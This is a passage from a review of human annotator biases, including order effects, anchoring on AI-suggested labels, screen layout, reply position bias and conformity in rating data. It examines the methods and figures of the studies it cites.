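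In the two true-or-false tasks, workers tended to alternate between answers. They judged whether one sentence followed from another in the first task, and which of two events came first in the second. Mathur and colleagues excluded workers who gave the same label to a whole batch. Among the rest, answering "true" lowered the log-odds of another "true" by 0.19 in the sentence task and 0.51 in the event task. A worker with an even chance of answering "true" after a "false" would do so after a "true" about 45% of the time in the sentence task and 38% in the event task.

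This is the opposite of repeating answers out of habit. Mathur and colleagues suggest workers may have felt the other answer was due, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. Alternatively, an item may have looked different because of its contrast with the previous one.

Scores for machine translations showed a slight pull in the other direction. Workers rated 100 translations per batch on a 100-point slider. Among reliable workers, a score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 among workers who failed the quality checks. For the reliable workers, the effect shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last. Habit and fatigue should both increase over a batch, so neither explains this decline. Mathur and colleagues think the workers were still learning to use the scale.

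Even a weak effect can distort the results when all the workers see the same order, as they did here. Averaged over 15 workers, translations that followed a good one scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. That comparison does not adjust for the quality of the translations, so part of the gap may be due to chance. The figure of 0.03, however, may be too low, because Mathur and colleagues measured quality by the average score of workers who had all seen the same order. They recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns the shared bias into independent noise.

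*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found that people applied the labels "hate speech" and "offensive" less often as they worked through a batch of tweets. Across 3,000 tweets that 908 people judged in batches of 50, the last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause but could not test this.

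A habit of repeating the usual label explains the drift poorly. Well over half the labels at the start of a batch were "offensive", so such a habit should have made that label more common over time. The drift itself is also somewhat uncertain. Each tweet kept the same position for all of its raters, so the later tweets may have been milder by chance. The statistical test also treated some 44,550 labels as independent, although they came from only 3,000 tweets.

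### Runs of identical labels in a Setswana project

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a stronger case of habit. Three students, all native speakers, labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They began with a training batch of 65 tweets, then labelled seven batches of 500.

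In a study by Abdulmumin and colleagues, agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. They used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. With five labels, this corresponds to a drop in raw agreement from about 94% to 68%.

The raters' runs of identical labels grew longer, averaging 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. The growth was clear for two raters and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the long runs as a sign of "autopilot", in which a rater keeps applying the same label without thinking.

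Runs also occur by chance, however. If each label is independent of the one before, the chance that two neighbouring labels match is the sum of the squared label shares, and the average run length is:

1 / (1 − sum of squared label shares)

The released dataset contains 520 positive (15%), 1,445 negative (42%) and 1,489 neutral (43%) tweets. If labels were independent, raters would repeat their previous label 38% of the time, the sum of the squared shares, and runs of the same label would average 1.62 tweets. The late runs are only about 0.1 to 0.3 longer, which means the raters repeated their previous label 41% to 47% of the time.

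The early runs, by contrast, are shorter than chance would produce with this mix of labels. The training batch was small and may have contained a more even mix. Three equally common labels would give an average run of 1.5 by chance.

A change in the mix of labels could also account for the late runs. A rater who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would produce runs averaging 1.85 tweets even if the previous label had no influence. Abdulmumin and colleagues compare the batches with one another, not with the run lengths that chance would produce given each batch's mix. They also treat runs of five or more as a conservative sign of careless labelling, but chance alone would produce about eight such runs in every 500 tweets with the released mix and about 16 with the 60% neutral mix.

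Suppose nevertheless that every repeat above the chance rate was an autopilot error. A rater whose runs averaged 1.9 would have mislabelled about 9% of tweets, and a rater whose runs averaged 1.7 about 3%. Two raters at the higher rate would disagree on at most an additional 18% of tweets. Raw agreement fell by about 26 points, so such errors cannot explain the whole decline.

The raters' speed does not support the idea that they were working on autopilot either. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the biggest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. Raters also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others. Practice alone could explain the faster pace.

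### Labelling at the same time

Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the best predictor of agreement among a tweet's three raters was how close together in time they had labelled it. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that raters who work at the same time have similar energy and apply similar standards to borderline cases.

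But the raters worked close together in time mainly in the early batches. The average gap between them was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. Anything else that changed as the project went on could produce the same pattern. Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the later batches overlapped with assignments, tests and the end of the semester. To separate the effect of the time gap from that of the project's stage, researchers would have to compare short and long gaps within the same batch.

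The figure of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for a task on which the raters otherwise often disagreed. The three raters stayed within a minute of each other over 901 tweets, so they were probably working in step, perhaps in the same room. The software did not show them each other's labels, but they could have talked, in which case part of the early agreement was conformity.

Most of the disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event was neutral and an explicit judgment was negative. The three raters may gradually have come to apply this distinction differently from one another, which would lower agreement even if they all considered every tweet carefully.

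### Shortcuts and repetition

Giving the same answer several times in a row is also a well-known way to save effort in surveys. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, studied effort-saving among 73 crowd workers who wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages. Writing questions is a different task from judging them, but it leaves more evidence of how people worked. The researchers recorded how long the workers took, how much they typed and how much they copied from the passage. They also noted whether the correct answer came first among the options, since a hurried writer tends to write it first.

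Workers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on tests of reflection, which use puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Their questions were also more often invalid or answerable by matching words in the passage. But the signs did not become more common as a worker wrote more questions. Their correlations with the number of questions already written were all between −0.09 and 0.02.

This looks more like a lasting difference between people than a habit that grows with practice. But the study could have missed a slow-growing habit, because Malaviya and colleagues asked workers to write no more than about 32 questions each. Someone who rates replies full time may rate more than that in a day.

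### What raters learn by rating

Practice can also make raters better. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in invented dialogues aimed at teenagers. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 174 others over the next two weeks, then labelled the original 30 again from scratch.

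The second time, raters took 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6 and felt surer of their answers, but they kept only 65% of their earlier technique labels. Some of the changes went in a consistent direction, with raters using the vague category "liking" 25% less often and the more specific "labeling" 46% more often. Raters acting purely out of habit would have kept their original categories.

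It is less clear that the new labels were better. Agreement between raters rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and stayed about the same among the others. The raters also found the work more demanding in the last round and thought they had performed worse. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who are learning become more aware of their mistakes.

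Language models did slightly better with the later labels. When the researchers gave a model 30 labelled dialogues as examples, its overlap with the correct techniques was 0.521 with the earlier labels and 0.536 with the later ones. The correct techniques were defined by the majority view of the same group of raters on the dialogues they had labelled in between. The later labels therefore fitted the rest of the raters' work better, which could reflect either skill or a settled routine. Raters had also attended a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues, so the improvement may not come from practice alone.

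### Running the outcome test on raters

None of these studies of raters included the outcome test, in which researchers make a once-correct label wrong and watch whether raters keep giving it. Mathur and colleagues and Beck and colleagues examined the order of items, Abdulmumin and colleagues examined runs and timing, and Markiewicz and colleagues repeated the items after practice. Their findings show that a label can depend on when a rater gives it and what came before, but do not establish that habit is the cause.

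The test would be fairly simple to design. One group of raters would practise for several days on health questions where the reply that advises seeing a doctor is always the better one. Another group would practise on questions where it is better half the time. The researchers would then tell both groups that this advice counts against a reply, and pay them for following the new rule. If the first group still chose the advice more often than the second, and the difference grew with longer practice, habit would be the likely reason. As Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' results show, the researchers would also have to check that each rater understood the new rule and wanted the payment.

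When companies revise their rating guidelines, they could run a rough test for habit by comparing experienced raters with new hires. The new hires never learned the old rule, so their mistakes show how hard the new one is to apply. If experienced raters make more mistakes than the new hires, and most of those mistakes follow the old rule, they may be acting out of habit or may not have read the update.

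## Anchoring on suggestions, question order and reference points

A habit takes practice to form, but what is on the screen can affect even a rater's first judgment. A suggested label, an earlier question or the quality of an earlier reply can each change the answer. The evidence for these effects is better than for habit, because researchers can randomly assign raters to different screens and compare their labels.

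### What anchoring is

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, the pull of a judgment toward something seen beforehand. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

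When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − own first estimate) / (suggestion − own first estimate)

Suppose a rater would score a reply 40, sees a suggested score of 80 and settles on 60. The rater has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the suggestion, so the weight given to the suggestion is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the rater ignored the suggestion, 1 means the rater adopted it fully, and a negative weight means the rater moved away from it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, and another study in which family doctors who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way.

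### Telling anchoring from good use of a hint

Moving toward a suggestion is often sensible. If the rater and the source of the suggestion are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best answer is halfway between their estimates, because the errors partly cancel. If the rater is typically off by 20 points and the suggestion by only 10, the best weight on the suggestion is 0.8 (20² divided by 20² + 10²). A rater who moves halfway toward a suggestion could therefore be giving it too much weight, too little or the right amount, depending on their relative accuracy.

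In the wheel of fortune experiment, the number is random, so it should have no influence on people's estimates. Suggestions in rating work usually contain some information, so researchers have to vary the suggestion while keeping the item the same. They could randomly assign raters to see a suggestion that is too high, one that is too low or none, and tell everyone truthfully how reliable the suggestions are. Anchored raters would give the suggestion more weight than its reliability justifies, and judges who did not know where the labels came from would find their labels worse than those of raters who used the suggestion sensibly.

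Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, used a design close to this one. Five trained students with a background in linguistics marked up the grammar of 360 sentences, giving each word a part of speech and linking it to the word it depends on. The researchers assigned the roles at random for each sentence. One student labelled it from scratch, and another checked that work. Two more each corrected the output of a different computer program without knowing its source. The fifth ranked the three finished versions wherever they differed, without knowing their sources.

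Both programs linked and labelled about 82% of words correctly when measured against the version that people had written. The first program scored 89% and the second 85% against the students' corrections of the first program's output. The scores were 84% and 88% against their corrections of the second program's output. The students' corrections were therefore biased toward the output they started from.

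The blind judges preferred the human-written label in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the program and the type of label. Following the programs therefore made the labels somewhat worse, which is evidence of anchoring and not just of sensible reliance. This happened even though the students were experienced and had to actively approve each word. Where both programs had suggested the same label, however, judges preferred the human one only 52% to 58% of the time, so accepting the shared suggestion did little harm to label quality.

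In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time seeing an AI's estimate. In a statistical model of their second answers, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with a ten-second countdown. It was lower when the AI was less accurate, but it did not fall to zero.

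The specialists' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI's help. But the AI did not help them judge whether a sample contained at least 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 cases, they switched from the right side of the threshold to the AI's wrong side. In 29 cases, they switched from the wrong side to the AI's right one.

No specialists repeated the task without the AI, so the weight of 0.44 is hard to interpret. First estimates contain random error, so a fresh second estimate would also tend to fall between the first and a reasonably accurate AI estimate. Some of the apparent anchoring may just be the result of people estimating again.

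### When raters see an AI's labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that suggested labels had a large effect on crowd workers. The number of participants differs between versions of the paper, one of which gives 410. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five workers labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4, either listed below the excerpt (with or without a note that they came from an AI) or already highlighted on the form.

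Without suggestions, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen were applied by a majority of the five workers. With suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. The share applied by all five workers rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the form highlighted the suggestions in advance.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels as an answer key to grade GPT-4. Their measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions listed as text. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, and only the answer key had changed. Similarly, the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its suggestions.

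The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's labels found 19.

It is less clear that the workers' labels got worse, because Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answer key and unaided workers showed only low to medium agreement. With 20 labels to consider, a worker can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may help them notice it. Workers with suggestions passed the comprehension checks as often as the others and did not work faster, so they were probably not just clicking through. To find out which labels were better, the researchers would have needed a blind comparison like the one Berzak and colleagues ran.

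The inflated score is a problem even if the suggestions helped. When all raters see the same suggestion, any error they accept from it is a shared bias. Raters also agree more often, which a developer could mistake for better labels. If the suggestions come from the model being tested, the test partly measures how persuasive its suggestions were.

### Catching an AI's mistakes

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with correct answers. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked them whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled where the errors were.

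The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight conditions, which combined three factors with two options each. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to type in the correct value when they flagged an error, and others did not. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured accuracy on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

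Neither the early figures nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. Participants did not become noticeably more suspicious after three wrong figures in a row, or complacent after three correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged each table afresh or arrived with firm opinions about AI. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best.

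People who had to type in the correct value flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. They were still slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct figures, although the abstract presents their behaviour as a harmful shortcut. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. A wish to avoid extra typing could explain why they flagged fewer figures, without any anchoring on the suggested number.

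Attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than demographic traits did. About 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about these attitudes a week earlier. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures.

Some of the sceptics' advantage may come from the high share of errors. If a rater flags an extra 10% of all figures, right and wrong alike, accuracy rises by about 1.4 points when four figures in seven are wrong. When only one in ten is wrong, the same habit lowers accuracy by 8 points. A company that hired sceptics to check a mostly reliable AI might therefore get worse labels. The version of *Bias in the Loop* published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026 still presents attitudes and typing effort as its two main findings.

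The experiment cannot measure how strongly the suggestions influenced participants, because everyone saw them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those they needed to understand the accounting rules to detect. Someone who did not understand the rules might have made the same mistakes without any suggestion.

### Why some studies found little bias

Other researchers have reported that suggestions hardly bias raters. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) had nine experts in medicine and teaching mark the steps of reasoning in students' diagnoses, such as proposing a hypothesis or evaluating evidence. Five of the experts saw suggestions from a model, with instructions to accept only what they would have marked anyway, and they accepted slightly more than half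 of the suggestions.

Experts who saw suggestions still agreed with the model more than their unaided colleagues did, by about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In medicine, a smaller gap remained in most later rounds without suggestions. Schulz and colleagues called the bias negligible mainly because experts with and without suggestions agreed with each other about as well as two unaided experts did. That is a lenient standard because unaided experts often disagree on this task, and each field had only two unaided experts.

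In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) also found little sign of harm from suggestions. They asked 21 students to label tweets about pandemic measures as supportive, opposed, neutral or unrelated. On 60 tweets that experts had also labelled, students without suggestions gave the expert label 71% of the time, compared with 91% for students who saw suggestions from a fixed model. Students accepted about 70% of suggestions in both rounds of work, which the researchers took as a sign that the students remained critical.

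However, the 60 test tweets were among the 200 expert-labelled tweets the researchers had used to develop the model. Its suggestions on them matched the expert label 97% of the time, compared with 68% on tweets held back from training. A student who copied every suggestion would have scored 97% on the test. Because so few suggestions were wrong, the test could show whether students made good use of correct ones but could detect almost no anchoring on wrong ones. The researchers also excluded a student who had accepted nearly every suggestion in under a second each. That is reasonable when building a dataset, but it removes the clearest case of over-reliance from the results.

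The studies therefore disagree more about whether suggestions do harm than about whether they influence raters. The size of the influence probably depends on how confident raters are in their own judgment. The experts in medicine and teaching knew the task and rejected almost half of the suggestions, while the crowd workers in New York's vaccination study faced 20 unfamiliar labels. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. The harm depends mainly on how often the suggestions are wrong and whether they come from a model that the labels will later be used to evaluate.

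### Screen layout and question order

The layout of a labelling screen can affect raters' labels even when the screen shows no suggestion. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 people whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. All five groups judged the same 3,000 tweets using the same definitions, and three people in each group labelled each tweet.

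| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

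People applied both labels, "offensive" and "hate speech", least often when the two questions were on the same screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. Survey respondents often settle for an answer that is good enough, and a rater who has ticked "offensive" may likewise move on without considering "hate speech". When the questions were on separate screens, raters had to answer each one.

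The order of the two questions mattered less. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second, a gap of 7.3 points. In the newer experiment, with two screens per tweet, the figures were 29.6% and 28.2%, a gap of 1.4 points.

Order made more difference when people went through the whole batch twice. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when they judged offensiveness on the first pass and 54.4% when they judged it on the second. This fits the decline in both labels over a batch that Beck, Eckman and colleagues reported in 2024, which Beck (2025) calls small in *Improving Annotation Quality*. Both findings come from the same research project, so this is not independent confirmation.

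Kern and colleagues then trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. The copies trained on two-screen labels made similar predictions about which tweets were offensive, with agreement of 0.86 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the copy trained on single-screen labels was lower, at 0.68 to 0.75. Every copy was trained on labels from different raters, so a change of raters alone is unlikely to explain why only the single-screen copy's predictions differed this much.

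The single-screen copy was also slightly less accurate on offensive language, at 77% compared with 79% to 80% for the others. Accuracy was measured on tweets labelled under all five layouts, most of which used two screens, so the lower score shows that the copy had learned a different standard but doesn't show that this standard was wrong. No layout stood out in this way for hate speech.

Layout can also affect how well raters agree when they compare outputs. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six trained raters at Google a new interface that let them highlight words shared by an article and its summaries. Average kappa was 0.46, compared with 0.59 on the old interface. But the raters had used the old interface for six months, and on the new one they also had to rank several summaries instead of choosing the best. Kappa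 reached 0.52 on the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity probably explains some of the drop.

### Does the first or second reply have an advantage?

The experiments with AI suggestions had raters assign categories and numbers, not choose between two replies. For preference labels, researchers have more often measured whether raters favour the first or second reply. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found a slight lean toward the second reply in a dataset that the chipmaker Nvidia released for training reward models. After the researchers combined several raters' judgments, the second reply won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%, which gives the second reply 53% of the wins when ties are excluded.

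The reply that raters read last may have impressed them more, but Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second replies. Raters also scored each reply separately for helpfulness, and the second scored higher in 39.3% of cases and the first in 33.9%. This is consistent with the second replies being better, but position could also have affected the scores, because raters saw both replies when they gave them.

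Swapping the replies tests the effect of position more directly. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of language models in several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the two replies reversed. Human evaluators gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, so position could have affected fewer than about one verdict in ten. Ordinary inconsistency would account for some of the changes.

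AI judges appear to be more sensitive to position than human raters, and their bias runs in the opposite direction. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, they favoured the first reply in every language and on every criterion. When judging the overall quality of pairs shown in both orders, they chose the first reply both times in 16.4% of comparisons and the second both times in 5.4%. They gave a consistent verdict in about 70%. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore make position effects worse. Randomising the order of replies largely cancels these effects for both humans and AI judges, along with any habit of choosing one side.

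### Ratings that depend on earlier behaviour

Anchoring pulls a judgment toward what came before. An earlier experience can also have the opposite effect if it becomes a standard of comparison, so that a mediocre performance looks good after a bad one. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with a virtual dog.

Online workers trained the dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green squares. After each step, they moved a slider between punishment and praise, which the software recorded as a number from −50 to 50. The researchers had programmed the dog's movements in advance. It made three trips. On the first two, some workers saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, some saw it avoid them but take a detour, and others saw it take the best route. On the third,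 all the workers saw it take the same detour.

The first step of the third trip was the same for everyone. Its average score was 9.8 among workers who had earlier seen the dog walk through the green squares, −18.3 among those who had seen the detour, and −10.8 among those who had seen the best route. The difference between the two negative scores could be due to chance, but both are clearly lower than 9.8.

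The workers seem to have been rating improvement as much as the step itself. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, a policy being the learner's current way of choosing actions. They model it with a quantity called the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value under the learner's current policy

Suppose an action is worth 5. When the learner's current behaviour is worth 2 on average, the action has an advantage of 3 and earns praise. Once the learner has improved to an average of 8, the same action has an advantage of −3 and earns criticism.

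MacGlashan and colleagues consider it good teaching, not a mistake, for a trainer to praise early progress and later expect more, and they designed a learning algorithm that interprets feedback this way. But such feedback violates the usual model's assumption that the same outcome has the same utility each time. An algorithm that treated the scores as fixed values would receive contradictory information about the same step.

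Comparing two replies side by side avoids much of this problem, because only the difference in utility matters and a standard that the rater applies to both replies cancels out. With single scores the standard still matters, so users who have got used to a better chatbot might give a thumbs-down to an answer they would once have liked, although an experiment with a virtual dog is only indirect evidence of that.

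## Conformity to other people's judgments

Conformity is a response to other people's judgments, whether the rater knows them or only guesses at them. It differs from anchoring, which can happen without other people, since estimates can shift toward even a random number.

Raters can agree without conforming. Ten raters may all reject a reply because each checked a date in it and found it wrong, and they would have rejected it even if everyone else had praised it. As with anchoring, the test for conformity is to keep the item the same and vary what the rater sees, in this case other people's judgments.

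### Two reasons to go along

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Under informational influence, a person treats other people's judgments as evidence about what is true. Under normative influence, a person goes along to meet others' expectations or to avoid standing out. A rater who learns that four colleagues marked a medical answer as wrong may conclude that they spotted an error. Another rater may still think the answer is right but mark it wrong to stay out of trouble.

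Informational influence normally changes what people privately believe, according to *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from a BCcampus textbook. Researchers therefore try to separate it from conformity that is only public by comparing people's public and private answers. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out a flaw in the usual comparison. The participant who answers privately still hears everyone else answer aloud, which may affect the result.

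A rater can have good reason to follow other people's judgments and still damage the dataset by doing so. Suppose raters judge whether a statement is true, and each is right 80% of the time. One rater thinks it is true, then sees that two others independently called it false. The odds that this rater is right fall from four to one in favour to four to one against, so the rater is more likely to be correct after switching. But the switched label only repeats what the other two said, and the dataset loses the rater's own judgment.

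If every later rater reasons this way, they all choose whichever label first gets two votes ahead. Economists call this kind of copying an informational cascade. About 6% of statements end up with the wrong label as a result, however many raters take part. A majority vote among 15 raters who had not seen each other's answers would be wrong only about 0.4% of the time.

### Asch's line experiments

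In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. He placed one participant in a group of actors, usually about eight, who gave their answers aloud. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the actors all named the same wrong line before the participant's turn. The 123 participants gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of these rounds, while people who did the task without group pressure made almost no errors. The 36.8% is a share of answers, so it does not show how many people conformed.

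Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments of the type Asch introduced, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Participants gave the wrong answer in an average of 29% of the critical rounds, with a range of 0% to 60% between experiments. In the experiments that copied Asch's method most closely, the average was 25%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries whose cultures put more weight on the group than on the individual.

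In the American experiments, people conformed more when the lines were closer in length, and less when the majority belonged to a different social group. Bond and Smith expected less conformity when the group would not learn the participant's answer, because hiding the answer should weaken the wish to fit in. They found no clear difference, but only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer from the group, so this is weak evidence against normative influence.

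Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern. The students gave the wrong answer in 33% of the critical rounds, and in 25% when they earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They then answered five political questions aloud. When the actors said trade unions should have more power, 72% of students agreed, compared with 29% when the actors said they should not. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

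Franzen and Mader consider this very close to the result for the lines, but the 38 points are the difference between two groups that actors had pushed in opposite directions. Nobody answered the political questions alone, so the effect of a single unanimous group may have been only about half as large. The students also answered in public, and some may have hidden their real opinions. Even so, the experiment suggests that group pressure affects answers on matters of value, where a rater cannot check who is right.

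Paying for accuracy does not always reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment in which 90 people identified figures they had seen earlier. A reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but the pattern makes sense if people who are unsure and want to be right use other people's answers as evidence.

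### Ratings by people who can see earlier ratings

To study social influence, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 visitors to an online music market listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so if only the music had mattered, roughly the same songs would have been the most popular in every world.

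Instead, different songs became hits in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts finished first in one world and 40th in another. Haldar explains in *The difference between a herd and a crowd* that the researchers measured a song's quality by its success among those independent visitors. By that measure, the strongest songs always did reasonably well and the weakest never became big hits, but the results in between were hard to predict. Attention may explain part of the effect, because visitors chose which songs to listen to and could start with the popular ones. Raters usually have to judge whatever items they receive.

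Lorenz and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem in a laboratory experiment by asking everyone the same questions. They had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts such as Switzerland's population density, paid them for accuracy and let them revise each estimate several times. Some students saw the average of their group's estimates, some saw every individual estimate, and some saw neither. Among those who saw other people's estimates, answers became more similar and confidence rose, but the groups as a whole did not become reliably more accurate.

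Such convergence reduces what a developer gains by hiring more raters. If the errors of n raters have a correlation of ρ, averaging their ratings is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is about five.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested social influence on real ratings, using a news site where users could vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with one false up-vote, one false down-vote or, in most cases, neither. Aral explained to MIT News that a high score may normally reflect either a good comment or the influence of earlier votes, and that random assignment separates the two.

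The false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. Both figures are relative increases. The false down-vote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it with up-votes. Positive herding varied by topic and by whether the viewer was a friend or an enemy of the commenter.

The experiment is strong evidence that one earlier vote can affect later ones, but it probably overstates how much an earlier vote would change a paid rater's opinion. The researchers attributed the herding partly to changed opinions and partly to more people deciding to vote. Paid raters have to label every item, so only the first cause can apply to them. Chatbot users choose whether to press the thumbs-up button, but they don't normally see how others voted.

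Visible popularity can also strengthen other biases. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, asked people to choose the best of several answers. People favoured answers near the top of the list, especially when those answers seemed popular. Popularity had a weak effect on its own but a stronger one when combined with other factors, such as a long list of answers.

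### Crowd workers who saw earlier votes

The experiment closest to paid rating is in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018). Workers on an online platform judged whether a document was relevant to a topic, and Eickhoff compared their answers with expert labels. Some workers saw, beside each answer, how many previous workers had supposedly chosen it. Eickhoff made up these counts, which showed anywhere from zero to all ten of the earlier workers calling the document relevant.

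Eickhoff showed workers false tallies of how many earlier workers had judged a document relevant. The higher the number, the more often workers called the document relevant, whether or not it was, which Eickhoff calls the bandwagon effect. Tallies near an even split had little effect, and majorities for "relevant" influenced workers somewhat more than majorities against it. Because the tallies were false, the effect can't be explained by workers noticing the same evidence as earlier workers.

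Eickhoff then showed workers the real votes of earlier workers. Accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, which Eickhoff attributes to workers copying early mistakes. This explanation is incomplete, because most early votes were correct, and copying those helps. If workers are about equally skilled, copying replaces right answers with wrong ones roughly as often as the reverse. Copying would lower average accuracy if mistakes clustered on documents that most workers misjudge. Workers may also have read less carefully once they could see a tally.

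A larger test covered 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, with three workers per pair. Accuracy was 69% when workers saw the true votes and 79% when they did not. The drop ranged from 22 percentage points on one set of news topics to 1 point on some medical topics.

If these figures describe the majority among the three workers, copying alone could explain a loss of this size. When three workers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If the second and third workers repeat the first worker's label, the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though each worker is still as accurate as before.

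### Pressure on raters who work alone

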